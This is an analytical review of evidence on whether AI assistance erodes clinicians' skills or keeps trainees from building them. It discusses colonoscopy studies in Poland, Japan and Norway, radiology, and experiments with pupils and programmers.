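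The measured differences between the earlier and later patients explain almost none of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the ADR, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the adjustment used just two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

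The waiting-list patients would have to be very different from the earlier patients to explain the whole fall. The later period had 587 more colonoscopies than the earlier one, counting those done with AI. Suppose that those 587 were the waiting-list patients, that the other 795 patients resembled the earlier ones, and that the doctors' skill stayed the same. The waiting-list patients would then need an ADR of about 14%, half the usual rate, to bring the unaided ADR down to 22.4%. A gap that large seems unlikely among patients of similar age and sex, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

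The results with AI are a reason to take this explanation seriously, because having fewer adenomas to find would lower the ADR with AI as well as without it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) critiques the study and cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the ADR from 36.7% to 44.7%, or by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors had gained as much from AI and nothing else had changed, their ADR with AI would have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, which is lower than before they had any AI, though not significantly so.

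The low rate on AI days may have other causes. The doctors may have become less thorough on those days too, and software can't mark a polyp that the doctor never brings into view. The AI may also have helped less than it does in trials. At Zhou's hospital, the ADR was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it.

Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same figures, which is that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. AI seems to raise the ADR by about 3 points compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but to lower it by about 3 points compared with the earlier period. The researchers suggest that using AI made doctors in the earlier trials worse at the unaided colonoscopies that served as the comparison. Zhou points out that checking this would require knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI at all.

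The study had no comparison group of similar centres without AI. Such a group would have helped to separate these explanations. If its ADR had also fallen that winter, AI could hardly be the cause.

### Workload and differences between centres

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired.

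The increase may exaggerate how much busier the clinicians were. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which replaced screening colonoscopies that it didn't count. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period, which are surprisingly similar numbers if the researchers included every eligible patient, as the paper describes. If they instead took about 200 from each centre, some of the apparent increase in work would come from how they collected the data.

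The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Those data would have helped to settle the question, because a drop would have suggested that doctors were hurrying.

The fall also varied widely between centres, as calculations from the paper's figures show.

| Centre | ADR before AI | Later ADR without AI | Change in points |
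|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

ADR fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high ADR in one period has probably had some luck, such as seeing more patients with adenomas, and will tend to have a lower rate in the next. This could explain why ADR fell further at Centre 3 than at Centre 2. But it is a poor explanation for the fall in the average across all four centres, because nothing suggests that the researchers chose them for their high rates.

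Still, the result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the ADR fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9.5-point fall to a 0.6-point rise. The result also depends on a few doctors. The ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, compared with a statistically non-significant fall from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. There is no obvious reason why AI would harm women's performance so much more, so it seems more likely that something changed for a few doctors with high rates, or that their earlier rates were partly due to luck.

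### What kind of growths the doctors missed

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.071), but it does little to undermine the main result because, at about 20%, it is almost as large as the relative fall in the ADR. A few patients have many adenomas, so the average varies a lot by chance and a real change is harder to detect.

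The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. Doctors may have kept finding the most important growths while missing more of the small ones. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a change of nearly half in either direction, so the study could have missed a drop of a fifth, like the one for adenomas overall.

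The ADR also leaves out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can become cancerous and are hard to see. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised this in a letter to the journal. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply (printed with the letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) that any loss of skill could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

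### Why three months is a short time to lose a skill

The 19 doctors performed an average of 39 of the AI-assisted colonoscopies in the study. They will have used AI in some others, such as the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers excluded, but in far fewer than the thousands each had done without it. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose skill so quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

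Romańczyk said the researchers could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. The researchers' paper cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while they used polyp-detection software, but that experiment does not show how they search once the software is off.

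Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors reallocate their skills. A doctor who can rely on software to spot polyps may watch each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing the bowel folds that can hide them. This could be a good use of her time when the AI is on. However, better exposure should also help on days without AI, so reallocation could explain the Polish result only if watchfulness also dropped a lot, and the study measured neither exposure nor watchfulness.

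In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori fairly described the study as designed to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

### No decline over three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The same doctors worked in both types of room.

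The researchers used propensity score matching to make the two groups of patients comparable. This method uses characteristics such as age to estimate how likely each patient was to be examined with AI, then pairs AI and non-AI patients with similar estimates. It left 2,356 patients in each group. The researchers also divided doctors into high detectors, whose ADR had been at least 25% before AI was introduced, and low detectors.

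They tracked the doctors' performance with cumulative-sum analysis, usually called CUSUM. In a simple version, one chooses a reference rate *r* and records a result *x* for each colonoscopy, which is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if she doesn't. After *n* colonoscopies, the running total is

*S* = (*x*₁ − *r*) + (*x*₂ − *r*) + … + (*x*ₙ − *r*).

With a reference rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to a doctor's running total, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of her first 100 patients reaches +5. If she finds them in only 20 of the next 100, she drops back to 0. Her adenoma detection rate over all 200 patients is 25%, which looks unremarkable, but the decline is easy to see on a graph of the running total, which rises and then falls.

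In work without AI, high detectors' curves showed improvement and low detectors' curves showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

The result for high detectors is especially reassuring because they kept up their performance even though regression to the mean should have lowered their rates. The researchers classified doctors by their earlier ADR, so some high detectors had probably been lucky.

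But CUSUM can easily miss a small decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, praises the method as independent of sample size. This is misleading, because the running total also drifts up and down by chance. With a reference rate of 25%, it takes roughly 200 colonoscopies to clearly distinguish a 6-point fall in the ADR from chance, and nearly 2,000 for a 2-point fall. The Japanese doctors performed 2,356 unaided colonoscopies in total, so a fall of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

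Doctors also gain experience over three years. If that experience raised their performance by 3 points and AI use lowered it by 3 points, their curves would look flat. Like the Polish study, this one had no group of doctors who never used AI.

As the editorial notes, the Japanese team included developers of the AI system, who had a stake in a reassuring result. Some of the Polish study's authors had financial ties to Olympus, which makes the software used there, but their result ran against that interest. The editorial wrongly states that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were highly experienced.

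### The dispute over missed cancers

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter on the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more high-grade adenomas (those whose cells look closest to cancer), and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggest that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

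The Japanese team's answer, *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), gives the figures below.

| | With AI | Without AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) | 0.009 |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) | 0.001 |
| Advanced growths overall | 4.1% | 4.7% | 0.39 |

The counts match the percentages if the percentages are shares of all the growths that doctors found, with roughly 2,300 or 2,400 growths in the AI group and 1,700 in the other. If they were shares of the 2,356 patients in each group, 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4%, not 4.6%, and 31 cancers would be 1.3%, not 1.8%.

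This would matter a great deal for Henry and East's argument. If AI helps doctors find hundreds of extra small adenomas, the share of growths that are high-grade falls even when doctors find just as many high-grade ones. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears. The difference in cancers remains but is barely statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04).

The reply argues that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would be unlikely to miss them with or without AI. More likely, the patients examined without AI happened to include more people with cancer, a difference the matching did not capture. This is plausible, but it would mean that the matching may have missed other differences between the groups too.

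The dispute is about what doctors find while AI is running compared with what they find without it. If AI had weakened their unaided skill, they should have done badly in the rooms without AI, but Henry and East complain that the doctors did better there.

Alongside the Polish study, the reply lists a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues (2025) on the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI. The reply concludes that studies of deskilling have differed too much in period, population and method to settle the question.

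### Taking the AI away in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how clinicians perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase and performed 5,013 in total between November 2021 and June 2025.

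The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma, but it depends on doctors' estimates of size and excludes smaller polyps.

Six of the doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either.

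For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). With a starting rate of 28.3%, the lower end of that interval corresponds to a rate of about 23%. The result therefore makes a fall of 6 percentage points unlikely but doesn't rule out one of 5.

Individual results varied so widely that picking one doctor from this group could easily give a striking example of deskilling or of learning. Three of the experienced doctors did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse. One fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though that doctor performed only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase.

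Because the AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, they may have relied on it very little. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing and that false alarms could be exhausting. If the doctors mostly ignored it, they would have lost little practice.

### Whether the three results conflict

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies of deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. The studies found different results, but they also measured doctors' unaided performance in different situations.

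| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all with over 2,000 colonoscopies | Doctors at one hospital, excluding novices | 6 experienced and 7 less experienced |
| Time with AI | About 3 months | 3 years | At least 100 colonoscopies planned |
| AI use during the unaided period | On other days | In other rooms | None |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
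| Unaided result | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No significant change |
| Comparison group that never used AI | No | No | No |

The Polish and Norwegian results are statistically compatible. Both confidence intervals include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall of about 4 percentage points from a starting rate of 28%. The results would also be consistent if AI use mainly makes doctors miss tiny growths, because the Norwegian study didn't count those and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

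Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so its effect on their unaided work may have been stronger, and that effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. In Norway, the experienced doctors performed their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about four months after those with AI. If they had searched badly for two weeks and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would hardly show it.

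The Japanese study is evidence against this explanation. Its doctors moved between rooms with and without AI for three years, and their performance did not decline. If alternating were enough to make doctors careless on days without AI, they should have been affected too. Some difference from the Polish doctors may have protected them, for example that their hospital helped develop the software and they knew its limits well. But the Japanese result makes it more likely that changes in patients or working conditions caused a good part of the fall in Poland.

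The conflicting findings come from connected research groups rather than rival ones. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and the Polish paper also lists him at the Yokohama hospital that the Japanese paper lists as the affiliation of Okumura's team.

### Radiology and other specialties

Studies in other specialties have mostly measured how clinicians perform while using AI, or how well AI performs alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and diagnosis across specialties and based the main findings on nine studies. Only the Polish study measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. Sánchez calls its result a "signal", meaning that it rests on one study or on a design that leaves room for other explanations. Because Sánchez selected studies by judgment and left out the Japanese and Norwegian studies, the review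 is weak evidence that nobody has measured unaided performance in radiology or pathology.

The largest radiology study in the review is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard reading, in which two radiologists read each image. AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. These results don't show how well the radiologists would read without AI after the trial. Radiologists who read 44% fewer mammograms get less practice, so one might expect them to lose some skill over several years.

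A trial like this could yield evidence on deskilling if the same radiologists read images for both groups. Researchers could then check whether the radiologists' unaided readings in the standard group got worse as the trial went on. They would need to score each radiologist separately, because a second reader can hide a loss of skill in the first, just as a good AI can.

Other findings in the review are not evidence of deskilling, though they are easy to mistake for it. In experiments with mammograms, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave wrong suggestions, but this is automation bias, which can happen the first time someone uses the software. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The trial compared two ways of working on the same cases, so it can't show how months of using GPT-4 would affect doctors'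 unaided performance.

Surveys measure how worried clinicians are about losing skills, not whether they have lost them. Scientific American reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a 2026 survey of US health-care workers were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. A radiologist may worry because she has read about the Polish study, even though she reads X-rays as well as ever. Another may have lost some of his skill without being concerned, because his results with AI are still good.

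## Why trainees who learn with AI may never build the skill

The doctors in the Polish study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI. A trainee who starts today may use it from her first week, so she has no earlier skill to lose. The argument that she may never build one has four steps:

1. People become experts by attempting varied cases, committing to an answer and finding out where they went wrong.
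2. If AI supplies the answer, the trainee doesn't have to attempt the case.
3. Her results with AI are good, so neither she nor her supervisors notice what she can't do alone.
4. She qualifies without the skill she needs to judge the AI's output.

Many trainees already use AI with little guidance. In a survey of graduate medical trainees cited in *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), 85.5% said they used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. The survey doesn't show how many let AI do their clinical reasoning.

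### What people learn from attempting an answer

Recalling something from memory, which psychologists call retrieval practice, usually strengthens the memory more than seeing it again does. In an experiment reported in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled slightly more (81% compared with 75%), but after a week they recalled less (42% compared with 56%). A trainee who asks AI for the possible causes of chest pain is rereading a list that she could have practised recalling by writing it down from memory.

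A trainee's own attempt can help her learn even if it is wrong. In *Unsuccessful Retrieval Attempts Enhance Subsequent Learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) asked people to guess the second word of a pair before seeing it. Although their guesses were wrong, these people later remembered the right word more often than people who had only studied the pair. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that people are especially likely to correct errors they made with high confidence. A trainee who was sure that an X-ray showed no fracture will therefore probably remember the fracture she missed. If AI marks the fracture before she looks, she never finds out that she would have missed it.

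People can learn more from practice that feels harder, and the psychologist Robert Bjork calls this kind of difficulty "desirable". Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003) taught students to diagnose heart conditions from ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Students who practised on a mixture of conditions got almost half of the new ECGs right, compared with about 30% for students who practised one condition at a time. Mixed practice forces students to work out which condition they are looking at, and they would not have to do this if an AI labelled the ECG for them.

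Doctors learn what an unusual case looks like by seeing routine ones. In an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*, the paediatrician Bimal Desai says that recognising asthma is fairly easy, and that the hard part is noticing when a child who seems to have asthma has something else. Joseph, also a paediatrician, recalls a family doctor who was alarmed by a child's loud wheezing. Joseph was less worried because the wheezing meant that air was still moving, and he would have been frightened if it had stopped.

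Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a week, and several used simple material such as word pairs, so extending their results to years of medical training is an inference. Attempting a problem is also not always the best way to start. Sweller and Cooper (1985) found that beginners in algebra learned more efficiently from worked solutions than from solving the same problems themselves. A student who has never seen a blood clot on a scan will learn little by guessing where one is. The never-skilling argument is more convincing for trainees who know enough to make a serious attempt.

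### One scan read in two orders

Suppose a woman is short of breath, and a radiology resident, a doctor training in the specialty, reads her chest scan to see whether a clot is blocking an artery in her lung.

If the resident reads the scan first, she follows the arteries branch by branch and finds a dark spot in a small one. It could be a clot, or the patient may have breathed during the scan and blurred the image. She decides the spot is from blurring and writes "no clot". The AI then marks the spot as a clot. She looks again with a senior radiologist, who points out that the edges of the artery are sharp, so the patient's breathing can't explain the spot.

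If the resident sees the AI's mark first, she goes straight to the spot, agrees that it looks like a clot and moves on. Her report is correct, and it took her less time.

| Part of the task | She reads first | She sees the AI's mark first |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Follows each artery | Looks at the marked spot |
| Interpreting | Thinks of both a clot and blurring | Judges whether a clot is plausible |
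| Committing | Writes down her own answer | Accepts or rejects the mark |
| Being corrected | Learns why she mistook a clot for blurring | Has made no mistake to correct |

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes this risk for a resident who sees an AI's classification of a fracture before forming her own. She may become very good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. Verifying is useful practice and may teach her to reject false marks. But it doesn't teach her to find what the AI failed to mark, because she has never had to search on her own.

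The order also affects how many of her mistakes she hears about. Suppose she would misread 200 of 1,000 scans on her own. The AI misreads 5%, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she reads first, the AI disagrees with 190 of her 200 wrong answers and 40 of her 800 right ones. A senior radiologist who settles these disagreements can show her 190 of her mistakes. If nobody settles them and she always believes the AI, she draws the right lesson 190 times and the wrong one 40 times. If she sees the AI's answer first and always accepts it, she learns about none of the 200 mistakes she would have made alone.

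### How good results hide the gap

Good results with AI can hide that a trainee never learned a skill, just as they can hide that an expert has lost one. If one resident reads 90% of scans correctly without AI and another reads 65%, but both accept every answer from an AI that gets 95% right, both score 95% and look equally skilled to their supervisor.

The second resident has "false proficiency", a term from a Perspective in *Nature Medicine* for competence that lasts only as long as the AI is available. Such a trainee "logs the hours but bypasses the mental work those hours are meant to provide", according to a passage from the Perspective quoted by OnlineMedEd, a medical education company.

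Trainees may not notice the gap. In a second experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students who had only reread the passage were the most confident they would remember it but remembered the least. Medical students also misjudge their own performance even when they don't use AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 157 first-year students examined virtual patients and 95–98% overestimated how well they had done.

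AI could make this worse by giving trainees explanations that are easy to follow. Graham McMahon, who heads a US accreditor of doctors' continuing education, warns of an "illusion of explanatory depth", according to ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026). People under this illusion think they understand how something works better than they do. Asking trainees for the reasoning can expose it. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident who had a "flawless" AI-generated note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

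### Where the argument comes from

In *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024), an interview study about software that reads ECGs, one clinician described worries that juniors "born into that system" would lose certain skills. Others thought the software could teach juniors how to read an ECG.

Abdulnour and colleagues discussed never-skilling in a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2025. They accept that trainees can benefit from handing rote tasks to AI, since this leaves more working memory for harder ones, but they see a danger in handing over complex tasks such as clinical reasoning. As a sign of the risk, they cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. That figure alone is not evidence of never-skilling, because students who had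 trained without AI might have missed just as many.

*AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, a May 2026 *Nature Medicine* Perspective by Ke and colleagues from Nan Liu's team, proposes three ways the harm could occur. As Cottingham summarises it, AI can keep students from developing clinical reasoning by supplying answers, students may not learn when to trust those answers, and they may become unable to monitor their own thinking.

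Ke and colleagues concede that "direct evidence from medical training is absent" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*, 2026). They base their concern on learning theory and early results from outside medicine. In the post *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, likewise calls never-skilling a risk model and a research agenda rather than a proven phenomenon.

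Comparing heavy and light AI users wouldn't supply the missing causal evidence, because trainees who are already struggling may rely on AI more.

*No Struggle, No Mastery*, a *JAMA* Viewpoint by Keren, Desai and West, also appeared in May 2026. Desai told Joseph that it raises three concerns: trainees need to work through real problems to master them, AI may let them bypass experience, and they may not learn to question their own thinking. A good doctor pauses to ask whether she has jumped to a conclusion and how she would know if she were wrong. A trainee who always starts from the AI's conclusion gets little practice at questioning her own thinking.

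*AI In Dental Education* argues that if a dental school lets students advance when their performance depends on AI, the school itself may be producing dentists who never built the skill.

### When experts no longer need a trainee's help

Even trainees eager to attempt cases themselves may lose the chance. Beane (2019) documented this in *Shadow Learning* among surgeons learning to operate with robots. He observed robotic and traditional surgery at five sites over two years and interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

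In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs someone to assist. The trainee starts in that role and does more of the operation as she improves. A surgeon using a robot controls several instruments from a console and needs much less help, so trainees took a far smaller part in robotic operations, and the approved way of learning that had worked well in open surgery stopped working.

Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, by stretching the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, practised with simulators and videos, and took on difficult operations with little supervision. They may also have been more talented or determined than the others, so it's unclear from the fieldwork how much of their success came from extra practice.

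The robots carried out the surgeon's movements and gave no advice, so Beane's study doesn't show what happens when trainees see AI answers. But AI could reduce practice in a similar way. In many hospitals, a resident drafts a report on a scan and a senior radiologist corrects it. If software wrote the draft, the senior radiologist could correct it directly, and the resident would lose both the practice and the feedback. Telling the resident to read scans before looking at the AI's answer wouldn't help if nobody gave the resident scans to read.

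*The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical education* reports that trainee doctors in London expected decision support, robotics and automatic image analysis to reduce their opportunities to practise. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a 2025 review, calls this loss of opportunities "upskilling inhibition".

### What trainees could gain from AI

AI could also give trainees much more practice than they get now. Liu, whose team wrote the *Nature Medicine* Perspective, told Cottingham that AI can give students far more cases than any single hospital can, along with instant feedback. Suppose a disease appears on one scan in 2,000, and a resident reads 2,000 scans a year. She has a 37% chance of seeing no examples that year. A training program could show her twenty in an afternoon, mixed with scans of similar diseases, and correct each answer immediately.

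AI feedback can be an improvement even if it is worse than an excellent teacher's, because many trainees don't have such a teacher at hand. A resident on a night shift may have nobody to compare her answer with until morning. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee family doctors in Germany suggested that easy access to AI may make up for gaps in supervision, but could also reinforce existing problems in their training.

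These benefits are compatible with the never-skilling argument, because the trainee can still attempt every case herself. Monnerat distinguishes AI that delivers answers from AI that asks questions and gives feedback, but one chatbot can do both. A resident may use it as a tutor one day and ask it for a diagnosis the next night, when she is tired and has patients waiting.

### Whether trainees still need the skill

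Some skills may no longer be worth learning. According to Tsim and colleagues, Ke and colleagues give a counterexample to their own worry: surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and don't need to. But surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery partway through a keyhole operation, for instance to stop heavy bleeding, which makes the example less reassuring.

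People also often compare AI to calculators. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial, says fears that calculators would ruin children's mathematics proved unfounded because schools adapted and preserved the core skills. It adds that the comparison may be imperfect because AI is moving into judgement and interpretation. Calculators also almost never get a sum wrong, so a pupil who can't check one loses little, but a doctor who can't check an AI that misreads one scan in twenty is much worse off.

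*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that lost skills will matter less as AI becomes more reliable. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the resident who reads 90% of scans correctly without AI and the one who reads 65% correctly each read 10,000 scans, and the AI is unavailable for 1% of them. When it is available, suppose the stronger resident catches 40% of its errors, the weaker one catches 20%, and neither wrongly overrules it.

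| | AI wrong on 5% of scans | AI wrong on 0.5% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors by the weaker resident while the AI is unavailable | 25 | 25 |
| Extra AI errors that she misses | 99 | 10 |
| Total | 124 | 35 |

With the less accurate AI, most of the harm comes from failing to catch its errors. This result assumes that people who read scans better alone also catch more AI errors. With the more accurate AI, total harm is almost three quarters lower, and most of what remains occurs when the AI is unavailable.

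That makes access to AI very important. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* points out that doctors in rural areas and poorer countries can't count on stable internet, devices or AI platforms. If the AI were unavailable for 20% of scans, the weaker resident would make about 500 extra errors on those scans alone, however accurate the AI was on the rest.

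## What students and programmers learn when AI helps

Researchers can test part of the never-skilling argument by randomly assigning learners to practise with or without AI, then giving everyone the same exam without AI. Without random assignment, the results are hard to interpret. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute after it was removed, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The help may have slowed their learning, but people who found the puzzles hard were probably also more likely to ask for it.

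Students have to take the exam without AI because good results with AI can hide a lack of skill. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies that compared the exam results of programming students who had learned with and without AI. They measured the gap as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average gap was 0.14 in favour of AI and not statistically significant, but it combined two kinds of exam.

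| Exam | Studies | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who learned with AI could still use it | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Nobody could use AI | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who learned with AI would beat about 78% of the other students when she could keep using it, and about 48% when she couldn't. The second interval includes both a modest gain and a modest loss in unaided skill. Six of the ten studies were quasi-experiments, which don't fully randomise.

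### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The remaining pupils had only their textbooks and notes, according to Knowledge at Wharton. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

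| | Practice grades compared with no AI | Unaided exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If pupils without AI averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50.

Pupils who used GPT Base did better in practice but worse in the exam, so a teacher who saw only their practice grades would have wrongly concluded that it helped them learn. Pupils who used GPT Tutor did much better in practice, but no better in the exam than those who practised alone, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented most of the harm without teaching pupils more than a textbook did.

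Bastani and colleagues report that pupils with GPT Base often copied its solutions, yet did not think they had learned less. Even high achievers who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Roediger and Karpicke's students were similarly overconfident after rereading a passage.

The trial is somewhat less precise than its thousand pupils suggest. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a simulation exercise based on it, explains that the researchers assigned about 50 whole classes to the three groups. Pupils in a class share a teacher, so their results are partly alike. With *n* pupils in classes of size *m*, the trial is about as informative as one that assigned this many pupils individually:

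effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 1,000 pupils, classes of 20 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the effective number is about 345. That is still much larger than most experiments on this question.

It is also unclear why GPT Tutor did less harm. It withheld answers, which made pupils attempt more of the work themselves, but it also used material from teachers, which may have made its help more accurate.

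### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All had instructions and could search the web, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

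Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. This is a large effect, at 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large.

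People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. This probably understates the time they saved, because the clock stopped at 35 minutes, before four of the 26 people without AI had finished the second task. Everyone with AI finished it. The people without AI learned more, even though some of them completed less.

The quiz tested three skills: understanding the library's concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors). The gap was largest in debugging and smallest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and splitting 14 questions three ways leaves few for each skill, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

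A plausible reason, however, is that the programmers without AI got more practice dealing with errors. The typical one ran into three during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as forgetting the keyword that makes a program wait for an operation to finish. A programmer who has tracked down that mistake herself is more likely to spot it in someone else's code, including an AI's.

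Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
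| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the other 12 averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, people chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't show that asking for explanations removes the harm. Those who asked may have been more curious about Trio, and the most curious half of the group without AI may have averaged far more than 69%. Anthropic makes no causal claim about these patterns.

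The experiment's conditions also encouraged participants to hand the work to the AI. The researchers paid everyone a flat fee and asked them to work as fast as they could. Participants knew a quiz would follow, but they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would soon need it at work.

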